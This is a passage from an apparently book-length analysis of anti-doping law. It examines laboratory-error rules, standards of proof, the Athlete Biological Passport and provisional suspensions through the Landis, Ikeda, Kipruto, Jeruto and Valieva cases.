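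Mistakes outside the laboratory help her only if they fall into one of four groups. Two are relevant to a urine test: errors in collecting or handling the sample, and failure to notify her that the laboratory would open her B bottle. The other two concern the biological passport, which records an athlete's blood or urine values over time, and missed tests or other failures to keep testers informed of an athlete's whereabouts. The same three steps apply to all four. If the federation instead mishandled her personal data, WADA could act against it, but she could not use the breach as a defense.

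If the federation never told her about the opening of her B sample, it can meet its burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and that nobody saw any irregularities. This is a weak substitute for her own expert, who might have noticed something the witness missed.

The second new comment concerns claims that a breach was so "fundamental" that it invalidates the finding, whatever effect the breach had. Under the 2027 Code, such a claim fails unless the athlete also shows that the breach could reasonably have caused the finding. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has used similar language about laboratories. In one case, an analyst had cut and pasted to rebuild the list showing the order of the samples, in a way that hid the changes. CAS held that this violated a fundamental safeguard of the transparency and authenticity of testing.

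The comment makes sense for clerical errors, since a missing signature cannot cause a steroid to appear in a urine sample. It is harder to defend when the breach destroys the evidence the athlete would need to show that the breach mattered. In the cut-and-paste case, CAS partly addressed this problem by ruling that a laboratory cannot disadvantage athletes by withholding specific information critical to their defense.

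### Two tests on Floyd Landis's sample

The American cyclist Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France after a comeback on stage 17. His urine sample from that day went to the laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry, near Paris, which WADA suspended in 2017. The laboratory reported synthetic testosterone based on two tests.

One test compared testosterone with epitestosterone, a related steroid that the body also makes. Taking testosterone raises the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, and a ratio above 4 to 1 is suspicious. The other test measured two forms of carbon. Manufacturers make synthetic testosterone from soy or yams, and it contains less carbon-13, the heavier form, than natural testosterone. The laboratory compares the carbon in substances that the body makes from testosterone with the carbon in a reference steroid that taking testosterone does not affect. Under WADA's criteria, a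 difference of 3 parts per thousand or more shows that the testosterone came from outside the body.

The American Arbitration Association's *Arbitration Award* (2007) dismissed the charge that rested on the ratio test. A WADA Technical Document required the laboratory to monitor at least three ions to confirm the identity of each steroid, but it had monitored only one, in both the A and the B sample. Bruce Goldberger, a forensic toxicologist who testified for Landis, said that more than ten compounds strongly produce the same ion. The laboratory could not rely on its general ISO accreditation, because WADA's requirement was more specific. USADA then had to prove that monitoring only one ion had not caused the finding, and it failed. The arbitrators did not decide whether the ratio had been too high.

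The carbon test did not depend on the ratio test, and earlier rulings had allowed it to prove doping by itself. Landis attacked it on many grounds, and the panel agreed that the laboratory had missed a monthly check on whether the instrument gave the same reading for large and small amounts of a substance. The checks on 26 June and 31 July were too far apart. But the laboratory had analyzed the A sample on 23 July and the B sample on 4 August, each within 30 days of a successful check. The controls had also worked, and reprocessing the raw data in four ways gave a positive result every time. USADA had therefore shown that the missed check did not matter.

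Landis also listed 39 errors in the paperwork, including corrections without initials or dates and a wrong sample number. The panel accepted that the laboratory had broken the rules on corrections, but found that his sample carried the correct number every time it went into an instrument. It warned that such "sloppy practice" might cause an organization to lose a case in future. Under the Code at that time, an athlete could shift the burden by showing a departure, whether or not it could have affected the result. Today the athlete must also show that it could have, so most of these errors would not shift the burden.

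Two arbitrators upheld the carbon result, and the third, Christopher Campbell, dissented (Lawrence Journal-World's *Landis banned for doping*). He thought the laboratory had made so many errors that no reliable evidence of doping remained. Goldberger had similarly argued that the pattern of mistakes made him distrust the whole report. Article 3 doesn't handle this argument well, because its test is whether a particular departure caused the finding. Yet a laboratory that makes many visible mistakes has probably made others that nobody noticed. In Landis's case, however, the reprocessed data and the B sample were strong evidence that no hidden mistake had produced the result.

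Landis appealed and got a completely new hearing. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008) reports that the carbon difference for the decisive substance was 6.14 parts per thousand in the A sample and 6.39 in the B sample. The laboratory required 3.8, which included 0.8 for measurement uncertainty. None of the other three substances exceeded 3.8 in both samples, but one was enough under the rules.

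A record of an August instrument check had since turned up. Landis's lawyers suggested it was forged, but the panel believed the technician who vouched for it and found no breach. It also accepted expert evidence that the fault Landis alleged could have changed the result by at most 0.03 parts per thousand.

CAS ruled against Landis in June 2008, upheld his two-year ban and ordered him to pay $100,000 toward USADA's costs. He admitted in 2010 that he had doped for years, but he still denied taking testosterone during that Tour.

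### Whose standards and whose experts

Some of Landis's experts worked in forensic or research laboratories and criticized the French laboratory for practices that would not have been acceptable in their own. Both panels held that this was irrelevant because an athlete has to show a departure from WADA's standard, not from a stricter one used elsewhere. The American Arbitration Association panel wondered whether the presumption was too lenient on anti-doping laboratories, but left that question to others.

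With a fixed standard, laboratories know in advance what they have to do, and panels cannot invent new requirements after a positive test. But WADA then decides how careful a laboratory must be before a panel will trust it. If WADA sets a requirement too low, an athlete cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that the laboratory should have done more than WADA required.

The choice of experts raises a similar difficulty. CAS preferred USADA's witnesses, who included Christiane Ayotte, the head of the Montreal anti-doping laboratory. Landis's side argued that she had a conflict of interest because WADA's ethics code for laboratories barred her from testifying in an athlete's defense. She replied that she gave honest opinions and had publicly disagreed with WADA. She had never testified directly for an athlete challenging a result, though she had sometimes advised against pursuing a case.

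The panel found her fair-minded, and her experience was a good reason to give her opinion weight. But if the people who know the tests best rarely appear for athletes, athletes will usually have to rely on outsiders, whom panels can easily discount. Landis's outside experts also harmed their own credibility. According to 6abc's *Cyclist Floyd Landis Loses CAS Appeal* (2008), the panel said they had acted mostly as advocates.

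### An athlete who won

The Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze tested positive for testosterone after winning the 2005 Dauphiné Libéré, a stage race in France. The same French laboratory analyzed his samples. Spain's cycling federation acquitted him in May 2006, and the UCI appealed. CAS rejected most of Landaluze's arguments but dismissed the appeal after accepting that one person had worked on both the A and the B analysis, which the laboratory standard prohibited.

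Cyclingnews' *CAS acquits Landaluze on technicality* reported the court's statement that the ruling "does not constitute a declaration of innocence". The headline is a little unfair to Landaluze, because having a second analyst check the first one's work, as the rule required, kept the same person from making the same mistake twice. If the case came up today under the same laboratory rule, he would have to show that using the same analyst could reasonably have caused the finding. He might well succeed, because this breach affected both samples.

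### What comfortable satisfaction means

The phrase "comfortable satisfaction" comes from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case in which a husband accused his wife of adultery. The High Court did not require the criminal standard of proof, but the judges thought such a serious allegation needed more careful proof than an ordinary civil claim. One of them wrote that the evidence should give the court a comfortable satisfaction that its conclusion was correct and just. CAS panels used the test in doping cases before the first Code adopted it.

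WADA compares the standard to the one most countries apply to professional misconduct. A doping ban resembles losing a medical license, since it can end a career but does not involve prison.

Panels must bear in mind "the seriousness of the allegation", so the more serious the charge, the stronger the evidence has to be. Lawyers often call this a sliding scale. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1396 & 1402 WADA & UCI v. Alejandro Valverde & RFEC* (2010) described the standard as always falling between balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Panels apply the same range even in cases of state doping, where much of the evidence may be hidden.

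An objection to this standard is that it sets no numerical threshold. One panel might ban an athlete when it is 70 percent sure and another might insist on 90, and neither would have to disclose how sure it had to be.

One way to set a numerical threshold is to compare the harm of the two possible mistakes. If wrongly banning a clean athlete is *k* times as bad as wrongly clearing a doper, a panel should ban only when the probability of doping is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50 percent if the mistakes are equally bad and 75 percent if a wrongful ban is three times as bad. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which would put the threshold at about 91 percent.

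This calculation also raises a problem for the sliding scale. A longer ban makes a wrongful conviction worse, but a more serious offense also makes a wrongful acquittal worse. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. Stronger evidence is justified only if the harm to a wrongly banned athlete grows faster than the harm to the rivals of a wrongly acquitted one.

A percentage range for the standard of proof would let athletes see whether panels were applying roughly the same test. Even a fixed percentage would not solve everything, because panels often have to judge whether a witness is lying, and any number they attached to that judgment would be a guess.

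### Why an error rate is not the probability of guilt

Suppose a test wrongly reports a steroid in one in every 1,000 clean athletes. That error rate describes only clean athletes, so it does not make it 99.9 percent certain that an athlete who tests positive took the steroid. As with salbutamol, the share of positives that are wrong also depends on who is tested, in this case on how many of them took the steroid.

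Suppose laboratories test 100,000 athletes, and the test catches 80 percent of those who took the steroid. The table shows the results for three levels of doping.

| Athletes who took the steroid | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 95 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 99 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but in the last one a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. Other evidence can change this. Suppose investigators also find messages that are ten times as likely to exist if the athlete took the steroid as if she did not. In the last row, the odds that she took it rise from 80:100 to 800:100, a probability of 89 percent.

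Panels skip this calculation when the B sample confirms the A sample, because the Code treats the two results as sufficient proof. This rule is defensible, since nobody knows exactly how many athletes dope, and the runner could fairly complain if the case against her grew stronger because many of her rivals were cheating.

The rule is also safe if false positives are rare enough. If the false-positive rate were one in 100,000, about 99 percent of positives would be correct even in the last row of the table. Athletes have no published rate to check this against.

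## Expert panels and indirect evidence: the Athlete Biological Passport

An endurance athlete can dope using only her own blood. A doctor draws a bag or two well before a race and freezes the red cells, which her body replaces over the following weeks. Shortly before the start, the doctor puts the stored cells back, and she races with more red cells than her body would normally carry. A laboratory analyzing her blood that day might find only her own cells and no drug for a B sample to confirm.

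Anti-doping organizations can still charge her with using a prohibited method, which they may prove by any reliable means. Their main evidence is usually the Athlete Biological Passport, an electronic record of one athlete's blood or urine values over several years. World Athletics formally introduced it in 2009. In a blood case, a statistical model picks out unusual values, and three experts then say what probably caused them.

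### What the blood values show

The passport relies mainly on two measurements. The first is the concentration of hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, in grams per deciliter of blood (g/dL). The second is the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, young cells that the bone marrow has only just released. When an athlete loses blood, her marrow makes red cells faster and the percentage rises. When she has more red cells than she needs, her kidneys make less EPO, her marrow slows down and the percentage falls.

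The OFF-score combines the two:

OFF-score = hemoglobin in grams per liter − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

With hemoglobin of 14.5 g/dL (145 grams per liter) and 1.13 percent reticulocytes, the score is 145 − 60 × 1.063, or about 81. Taking blood out lowers hemoglobin and raises reticulocytes, so the score drops. Putting it back has the opposite effect.

Hemoglobin is harder to interpret by itself because it is a concentration. Heat, hard training and rest all change plasma volume, so the reading can rise or fall while the number of red cells stays the same. Reticulocytes help because a change in plasma volume has little effect on how fast the marrow makes red cells.

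### How the model narrows to one athlete

The adaptive model compares each new value with the range expected for that athlete. It is a Bayesian method, which starts from a general expectation and revises it as evidence about the athlete comes in. The general expectation comes from a large group of athletes who were not doping, and it accounts for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and the measuring instrument.

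As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose clean women's long-run hemoglobin averages have a mean of 13.5 g/dL and a standard deviation of 0.9, and each woman's readings vary around her own average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the runner's first test, nobody knows her average, so both kinds of variation count. The combined standard deviation is √(0.9² + 0.5²), or 1.03, and 99 percent of clean readings would lie between about 10.8 and 16.2.

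She then gives five samples that average 13.0. Her own results now carry about 16 times the weight of the general figure, so the estimate of her personal average moves to 13.03, and the expected range for her sixth sample narrows to between about 11.6 and 14.4. A reading of 15 would have been unremarkable on her first test but is now outside her range. Further samples would hardly narrow the range, because her results would still vary from test to test.

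All this assumes that the earlier samples reflect her normal state. If she was doping or had an undiagnosed illness throughout, the model's baseline for her would be wrong.

World Athletics uses limits with a specificity of 99 percent, so about one clean reading in 100 will fall outside the range for a given marker. A limit of 99.9 percent would flag about one in 1,000. Because athletes give many samples, even clean ones will sometimes be flagged. If the readings were independent, a clean athlete with 31 samples would have about a 27 percent chance of at least one flag on a single marker at 99 percent, and a 3 percent chance at 99.9. The model also calculates how unusual the whole sequence is, which is more informative than one reading.

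A flag means the value would be unusual in a healthy athlete who was not doping. Illness, altitude, a badly stored sample and a transfusion can all make a value unusual, and the model does not identify the cause.

### From a flag to a charge

Experts make that choice. WADA's standard for results management, quoted in CAS's *World Athletics (WA) v. Norah Jeruto*, sets out the procedure. An Athlete Passport Management Unit, the office that looks after passports, sends the profile to one expert, who sees a code number instead of the athlete's name. If that expert considers doping likely, the unit sends the profile to a panel of three that includes the first expert.

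To reach an opinion of "likely doping", all three experts must conclude that the athlete highly likely used a prohibited substance or method and that any other cause is highly unlikely. The unit then compiles the laboratory documents, and the experts review the case again. If their opinion is unchanged, the unit reports an adverse passport finding and the athlete may offer an explanation. The organization brings a charge only if all three experts still hold that opinion after reading the explanation.

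The athlete's anonymity is only partial, because the experts need to know when the athlete competed. In the case of the Japanese race walker Koki Ikeda, their first opinion referred to samples taken just before the men's 20 km walk at the 2023 World Championships, which leaves a fairly short list of possible athletes.

### Koki Ikeda's blood in 2023

Ikeda won the silver medal in the 20 km walk at the Tokyo Olympics. World Athletics collected 31 blood samples from him between February 2019 and February 2024, and the case against him relied on four of them. The table compares those four with an ordinary sample from April 2023, using figures from the World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal*. The decision lists a score of 91.22 for sample 27, but the score calculated from its hemoglobin and reticulocyte figures is 93.2.

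| Sample | When | Hemoglobin (g/dL) | Reticulocytes (%) | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 April | 14.5 | 1.13 | 81.2 |
| 25 | 20 June | 11.0 | 4.38 | −15.6 |
| 27 | 16 August | 15.7 | 1.13 | 93.2 |
| 28 | Eve of the championship race | 15.7 | 1.08 | 94.7 |
| 29 | 13 September | 15.1 | 0.74 | 99.4 |

The experts called this "a straightforward doping scenario". On their account, Ikeda had two or three bags of blood withdrawn before the June sample, his marrow made up the loss, and he had the blood put back before the championships in August. Withdrawing blood is not a violation, so he was charged with putting it back.

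The Athletics Integrity Unit, which runs anti-doping for World Athletics, received the experts' first opinion in April 2024. Ikeda gave an interview in June and a written explanation with four medical opinions in July. The experts rejected the explanation in October, and the unit charged and provisionally suspended him on 1 November.

His explanation was that he had an inherited tendency for his red cells to break down (hemolysis), and that the pounding of his feet in hard training had made it worse. He also thought that a painkiller, the stress of a knee injury or both had made his gut bleed. By August, he said, he was training less hard and eating better, and his blood had recovered naturally.

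### Why the tribunal banned him

The tribunal sat for three days in February 2025 with 2,655 pages of documents. It found that the June sample showed a loss of roughly a liter of blood, and it concluded from the high reticulocytes that most of the loss was recent. Masayuki Yamamoto, a professor at Tohoku University who testified for Ikeda, suggested a gradual loss, but the tribunal could not reconcile this with the reticulocytes. It also thought Ikeda would almost certainly have noticed losing so much blood through his bowel or urine. No medical record mentioned such an event, although he had ready access to Japan's national sports science institute.

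There was little evidence that Ikeda's gut had been bleeding. One doctor had written that his mild anemia might come from too little protein or from bleeding caused by painkillers, but nobody followed up the second possibility. Ikeda remembered black stools, which he had attributed to iron tablets at the time. The tribunal reasoned that a small bleed would not explain the reading and that he or his doctors would have noticed a large one. Published research on hemolysis in athletes described only mild cases.

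For August and September, the tribunal accepted the experts' argument that a body recovering from anemia keeps its reticulocytes high for some time. Ikeda's had fallen while his hemoglobin climbed, which suggested that the extra red cells came from outside his body. The tribunal also doubted that he had a lasting predisposition, because his readings had been steady for years, and it noted that the change came just before a major championship. It banned him for four years.

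The June sample is very hard to explain away, but the August samples are less striking than the tribunal's summary suggests. Ikeda's reticulocytes around the championships were 1.13 and 1.08 percent, within the range of 1.01 to 1.17 found in three samples from earlier in 2023. Only the September figure of 0.74 was clearly lower. His hemoglobin of 15.7 equaled his previous high. By the experts' own account, his marrow had already restored his blood to its usual level before the transfusion, so the transfusion has to explain only the final rise from about 14.5 to 15.7. The experts had also attributed his earlier swings in hemoglobin mainly to plasma volume, which changes as athletes reduce training before a race.

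The experts had better evidence in the youngest reticulocytes, which show most directly how hard the marrow is working. These made up between 8 and 12 percent of his reticulocytes earlier in the year and between 4 and 6 percent in the three later samples. But in sample 14, from an earlier year, the share was 20.7 percent, even higher than the 19.4 percent in June 2023. The experts advised caution about samples 14 and 15 and left them out of his normal range. The earlier spike could mean an earlier blood withdrawal or, as he said, a recurring medical problem.

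Ikeda also offered blood tests that he had arranged privately. Following an earlier CAS ruling, the tribunal gave them little weight because an athlete can choose when to take such tests and which results to disclose. It also discounted them because they measured markers such as haptoglobin and bilirubin, which WADA does not use to detect doping. That is a poor reason, since doctors use both to diagnose hemolysis, and hemolysis was the question. The experts made a better objection, that the tests had left out free hemoglobin in the serum, the main sign of red cells breaking down inside the blood vessels.

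### The appeal

Ikeda appealed to CAS in March 2025. CAS heard the case on 11 and 12 May 2026 and cleared him on 23 October 2026. According to its statement, which ABC Color's *El TAS estima el recurso del marchador japonés Ikeda* (2026) quotes at length, nobody disputed that his values were abnormal, but the panel found a physiological explanation plausible. It said Ikeda had established several factors that accounted for the abnormal values, including personal medical conditions, and that his evidence was much fuller and more specific than at the first hearing. CNA reported that the panel found World Athletics had not established the charge.

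CAS announced its result before publishing its full reasons. The Athletics Integrity Unit said it would not comment until the full decision was published, according to Metro Libre's *El TAS anula la suspensión por dopaje del atleta japonés Koki Ikeda*. The most useful detail will be how the panel dealt with the September reticulocytes, because a medical condition that explains a sudden loss of blood in June does not automatically explain a slow marrow three months later.

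The standard of proof helped Ikeda more than Contador or Moore because they had to explain drugs in their urine, while the evidence against Ikeda was only unusual blood. World Athletics had to prove use to comfortable satisfaction. An earlier CAS panel, quoted by the World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal, explained this as meaning that an innocent explanation is remote enough to exclude. A plausible illness was therefore enough for Ikeda if the panel could not call it remote, even if it was less likely than doping.

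He was out of competition for almost two years and missed the 2025 World Championships in Tokyo. The first tribunal took about three and a half months from the charge to its decision. CAS took about 19 months to decide the appeal, including five months after the hearing. The tribunal had also disqualified all his results from 20 June 2023 to 1 November 2024, including his seventh place at the Paris Olympics, but CAS overturned that penalty along with the rest of the decision.

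### Kipruto and Jeruto

Rhonex Kipruto, a Kenyan long-distance runner, similarly argued that natural characteristics of his body and various medical conditions had produced the irregularities in his passport. The tribunal rejected this argument and banned him for six years in May 2024. CAS (2026) upheld the violation on 16 April 2026. Its panel found that blood manipulation had caused his profile, and that the medical condition he relied on, which CAS's summary does not name, did not meet the diagnostic requirements.

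He lost every result from 2 September 2018 to 11 May 2023, when his provisional suspension began, so a passport case can reach back more than four years. His six-year ban combined the usual four years with two for aggravating circumstances, because World Athletics alleged that he had doped his blood several times as part of a deliberate and sophisticated program. CAS thought one extra year was proportionate and cut the ban to five.

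The main difference between the two outcomes seems to be the medical evidence. Both athletes attributed their abnormal values to medical conditions, but CAS accepted that Ikeda had demonstrated his and found that Kipruto had not met the criteria for his. Athletes therefore carry much of the practical burden of proof, even though the formal burden is on the federation. Ikeda had six lawyers and two professors speaking for him at his first hearing, and he won only after losing there and bringing more evidence. An athlete with the same illness and less money would probably have served the ban.

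World Athletics has also lost a case in which its own tribunal disagreed with the experts. Nordot's *Former steeplechase world champion Jeruto cleared to race by CAS* reported that Norah Jeruto, a Kenyan-born steeplechase world champion who competes for Kazakhstan, blamed her unusual values on a coronavirus infection and ulcers. The tribunal cleared her in October 2023. World Athletics appealed, seeking a four-year ban, but CAS (2024) dismissed the appeal on 25 June 2024, a week after the hearing and in time for the Paris Olympics. A charge requires three experts to agree, so a unanimous expert opinion had failed to persuade either panel.

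### Objections to the expert stage

Ikeda's lawyers at times attacked the integrity of the expert panel, but the tribunal accepted that the panel's members had considered his arguments conscientiously. Even honest experts, though, can find it hard to judge their own work. The panel that attributed Ikeda's profile to doping in April 2024 also assessed his explanation in October and wrote two more opinions answering his later arguments. It reached the same conclusion all four times, and two of its members defended that conclusion at the hearing. The tribunal declined Ikeda's request to appoint its own independent expert.

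Keeping the original experts has advantages. They know the file, and each of them gets several chances to withdraw support and end the case. If the organization could replace them after the athlete had explained himself, it could look for a friendlier panel. It would be better to add three new experts at that stage, show them the profile and the explanation but not the first panel's opinion, and require both panels to agree. This would cost more, but few of the athletes tested reach that stage.

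Experts may be right that an illness is very rare, but it can be much more common among the athletes the passport flags. Suppose that among 10,000 athletes, 20 dope in a way that produces a certain pattern and five have an illness that produces the same one. The illness affects only one athlete in 2,000, yet it accounts for one in five of the suspicious profiles. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein was diagnosed with an inherited blood disorder after CAS had banned her over high reticulocytes. The procedure lets athletes explain a suspicious profile, but this helps those who are ill only if they can get a diagnosis in time. Panels ask for a diagnosis because any athlete can claim to have a rare condition, as Kipruto's case shows.

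Experts also draw on their knowledge of doping, not just physiology. Yamamoto and his colleague Ritsuko Shimizu calculated that the supposed withdrawal would have taken between 20 and 24 percent of Ikeda's blood and might have endangered his life. Laura Lewis, the US Anti-Doping Agency's science director and a member of the panel, replied that careful dopers of his size could manage it by replacing the fluid. The tribunal noted that Ikeda had called nobody with her experience of both sports physiology and blood doping. Landis's outside experts had been at a similar disadvantage.

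WADA requires passport experts to understand sport as well as blood, because a hematologist who knew nothing of altitude camps or tapering might mistake ordinary training effects for doping. The competition calendar is also relevant evidence, since a transfusion makes most sense just before a race. But a panel risks counting the timing twice. The experts mentioned the championships in reaching their opinion on Ikeda, and the tribunal then cited the same timing as a separate reason to believe them.

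Charges can also rest on a small part of the record. In a case decided in 2026 and published by Sport Resolutions, World Athletics charged an athlete named Chepkwony over two samples, taken five days apart, out of 17. With so few readings, it matters a great deal whether another three experts would have interpreted them the same way.

The experts' unanimity is not enough to answer that question, because the three write a joint opinion and one of them has already called the profile likely doping. WADA could find out by sending the same anonymous profiles to many experts working alone. Some profiles could come from volunteers who had their own blood drawn and transfused back in supervised studies, and others from patients with known blood disorders. The results would show how often experts agree and, more importantly, how often they mistake an illness for a transfusion.

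## Provisional suspensions before the hearing

World Athletics provisionally suspended Koki Ikeda, so he could not compete while he waited for his first tribunal. A provisional suspension is not a finding of guilt. Sports bodies use it because a case can take months or years, and a doped athlete could keep beating clean ones in the meantime. However, some athletes who are later cleared also have to sit out.

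### When a suspension is mandatory

A provisional suspension is mandatory for the runner's steroid but optional for specified substances such as salbutamol, so the UCI could let Chris Froome keep racing. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) also makes suspension optional for violations that involve no positive test, such as refusing to give a sample.

The 2027 edition also makes suspension optional for cocaine and other "substances of abuse". Athletes who use one of these outside competition, for reasons unrelated to sport, will usually get a two-month ban, so a mandatory suspension could easily last longer than the ban.

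In a biological passport case, the mandatory suspension begins only with the charge. Ikeda could therefore compete at the Paris Olympics while the experts were still considering his explanation. In a comment on the 2027 rule, WADA notes that an organization may choose to suspend the athlete earlier.

*The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that a suspended athlete may not take part in any activity that a sports body or its clubs organize, including team training. She may still go for a run with friends, even if they are elite athletes. The 2027 Code also makes clear that a club may keep paying a suspended athlete it employs.

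### Who benefits from credit

If a panel bans the runner, it subtracts the time she has already spent suspended. After 14 months of provisional suspension, a two-year ban would have ten months left. An athlete facing only an optional suspension can accept one voluntarily and immediately start earning credit toward any ban. She can withdraw her acceptance later, but she then loses all the credit.

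Credit for time served does not help an athlete who wins her case, because there is no ban to subtract it from. If the panel cleared the runner after 14 months, she would have lost that time. Innocent athletes therefore have the strongest interest in getting a suspension lifted early.

### Getting a suspension lifted

Under the 2021 Code, the organization must offer the athlete either a provisional hearing, which deals only with the suspension, or a fast full hearing. She can get a mandatory suspension lifted only by showing that the violation probably involved a contaminated product, or that she took a substance of abuse in circumstances that would qualify her for the short ban. If she argues contamination, WADA can appeal a decision to lift the suspension, but she cannot appeal a refusal.

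The contamination ground also leaves out some sympathetic cases. According to a comment in the 2021 Code, the lighter sanction for contaminated products covers only products that have gone through some manufacturing process. Contaminated drinking water therefore does not count, although an athlete who drank it would typically bear no fault.

Article 7.4 of the 2027 Code changes the timing, the grounds and the appeals. A mandatory suspension now starts with the notice of a positive test, whereas the 2021 rule said "promptly", which WADA admits often meant a long time. The organization can then lift the suspension if the athlete shows that one of these outcomes is likely:

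- a finding that she committed no violation;
- a finding that she bore no fault;
- a reprimand without a ban, because the drug came from a contaminated source;
- a suspension already longer than the ban that the organization proposed in its charge letter.

The new contamination ground covers more sources, but the athlete must be likely to get a better result at the hearing. Suppose the runner can show that a mislabeled vitamin pill probably caused her positive test, but she was careless and will probably get a six-month ban. A panel could lift her suspension under the 2021 rules, but under the 2027 rules she would have to wait until she had served more time than the charge letter proposed. That would not help her much if the letter proposed four years.

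The 2027 Code defines "likely" as well-founded, which is somewhat less than a balance of probability but much more than merely possible or plausible. The athlete needs concrete evidence, but she does not have to show she will probably win.

To challenge a provisional suspension, an athlete must first ask the organization that imposed it to lift it. If the organization refuses, it may let her go to its hearing panel, but it doesn't have to. She can appeal a refusal to CAS, where a single arbitrator decides. Under the 2021 system, athletes below international level generally had to appeal to a national body instead. WADA extended the right to appeal to CAS to all athletes after the English barrister Michael Beloff advised it on human rights. He reasoned that if WADA could take a suspension to CAS, athletes must be able to do so too. The main case continues as normal during the appeal.

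The 2027 Code also allows the other parties to appeal directly to CAS when an organization lifts a suspension or declines to impose one. This right matters most when a national agency is lenient with its own athlete, which WADA suspected in the best-known case about provisional suspensions.

### Kamila Valieva at the Beijing Olympics

Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater, was 15 when she gave a urine sample at the Russian championships on 25 December 2021. The Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) had ordered the test, and the Stockholm laboratory that analyzed the sample did not report the result for more than six weeks. WADA said RUSADA had not marked the sample as a priority.

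Valieva's sample contained the heart medicine trimetazidine, which is not a specified substance. According to CAS, she won gold with the Russian team on 7 February 2022, and the organizers postponed the medal ceremony because of the finding. RUSADA suspended her on 8 February, and its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day.

She suggested that she had come into contact with her grandfather's medicine. *Court of Arbitration for Sport lifts suspension*, a note by Australian barristers in CommBar Matters, reports that two scientists said the concentration was consistent with contamination but also with the last traces of a full dose. The clenbuterol cases had the same ambiguity.

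The International Olympic Committee (IOC), WADA and figure skating's federation, the International Skating Union (ISU), asked CAS to restore the suspension. CAS keeps a temporary division at each Olympics for urgent cases. Its panel heard this one by video from 8:34 p.m. on 13 February until 2:10 a.m. the next morning (CAS, 2022). It ruled later on 14 February, the day before the women's event began.

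The panel let her skate, for three main reasons:

- **Protected status.** Athletes under 16 are "protected persons", who can receive lighter penalties and face different rules of evidence. The rules did not specify how provisional suspensions should apply to them, and the panel treated hers as optional.
- **The late result.** She learned of the finding in the middle of the Games through no fault of her own, which made it harder for her to gather evidence.
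- **Irreparable harm.** She had not tested positive in Beijing, and nobody could give her the Olympics back if she was later cleared.

WADA (2022) objected that the panel had not applied the Code, because the suspension was mandatory and there was no exception for protected persons. WADA's reading fits the text better, since the drafters mentioned protected persons in the articles on penalties but not in the article on suspensions. But the panel's concern was reasonable, because the rules might have kept a 15-year-old out of the Olympics for a violation that could end in a reprimand.

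The 2027 edition does not settle this disagreement. Article 7.4 still has no express rule for protected persons, and its ground about a likely reprimand covers only contamination. If the same case arose in 2027, a panel that applied the article as written would probably keep the skater suspended, because fitting the concentration does not make an explanation well founded. Another panel could still decide, as this one did, that the article leaves a gap.

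### The final award

In January 2023 RUSADA's disciplinary committee found that Valieva had committed a violation but bore no fault, and it canceled only her result from the day of the test. WADA, the ISU and RUSADA itself each appealed, according to the CAS award.

CAS ruled on 29 January 2024, almost two years after the Games. The panel banned Valieva for four years because she had not shown that the violation was unintentional. *Court of Arbitration for Sport hands Kamila Valieva four-year suspension*, an article on the Olympics website, reports that CAS did not accept her age as a reason to shorten the ban. Dopinglist's *CAS bans Russian figure skater Valieva for 4 years* reproduces the court's announcement that the ban ran from 25 December 2021, with credit for any provisional suspension. She lost all her results from that date, including her 2022 European title.

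This does not prove that the panel in Beijing made a mistake. It had to decide overnight on the evidence then available, and Valieva lost in 2024 because she could not prove her explanation. Nobody proved that she had taken the drug deliberately.

### The test for interim relief

The Beijing panel drew on the test that CAS generally uses for temporary orders before a final ruling. Arbitrators consider whether the applicant is likely to win the main case, whether she would suffer harm without the order that a later ruling could not repair, and whether her interests outweigh those of the other side. Courts in many countries use similar tests.

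Irreparable harm rarely helps arbitrators distinguish one athlete from another, because almost any athlete suspended just before an Olympics will suffer it, whether or not she doped. If it were enough to lift a suspension, mandatory suspensions would have no effect when they matter most.

The panel's decision therefore has to rest mainly on the prospects of success, but its published reasons contain little about them. The evidence gave Valieva weak support because the concentration fitted both explanations and she would eventually have to prove hers. The late result did affect her prospects, because it left her only days to find experts or test the medicine. This made the strength of her case more uncertain, but it did not make her innocence more likely.

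In balancing the interests, the panel gave great weight to the harm Valieva would suffer if suspended, but her rivals also faced irreparable harm. A skater who finished fourth behind a doped winner could never stand on the podium in Beijing, even if she received a bronze medal years later.

### What a mistake would have cost

| Decision before the women's event | If CAS later cleared her | If CAS later banned her |
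|---|---|---|
| Let her skate | Her result would stand | The ISU would have to correct the results, and rivals might miss their ceremony |
| Keep her out | She would miss the event for nothing | The results would be right from the start |

The actual case fell in the top right-hand corner of the table, but it did less damage than it could have. The IOC had announced that it would hold no medal ceremony for the event if Valieva finished in the top three. She led after the short program but fell repeatedly in the free skate and finished fourth, so the three medalists received their medals in Beijing.

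The team event was already over when RUSADA suspended her, so no ruling on the suspension could have kept her out of it. Golden Skate's *Kamila Valieva* records that the United States finished second and Japan third. After the 2024 award, the ISU moved them up to gold and silver. Their skaters received those medals in Paris in August 2024, two and a half years after competing. If the laboratory had reported the sample in January, RUSADA could have resolved the suspension before the Games and the team could have chosen another skater.

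The *k*/(*k* + 1) threshold from the standard of proof also works for provisional suspensions. Arbitrators should suspend an athlete when the chance of an eventual ban is above it. Here *k* is how many times worse it is to keep out an athlete who is later cleared than to admit one who is later banned. If missing the Olympics counts as 10 units of harm and a wrong result that the sport later corrects counts as 4, *k* is 2.5 and the threshold is about 71 percent. If the correction helps rivals so little that the harm to them is also 10, *k* is 1 and the threshold falls to 50 percent.

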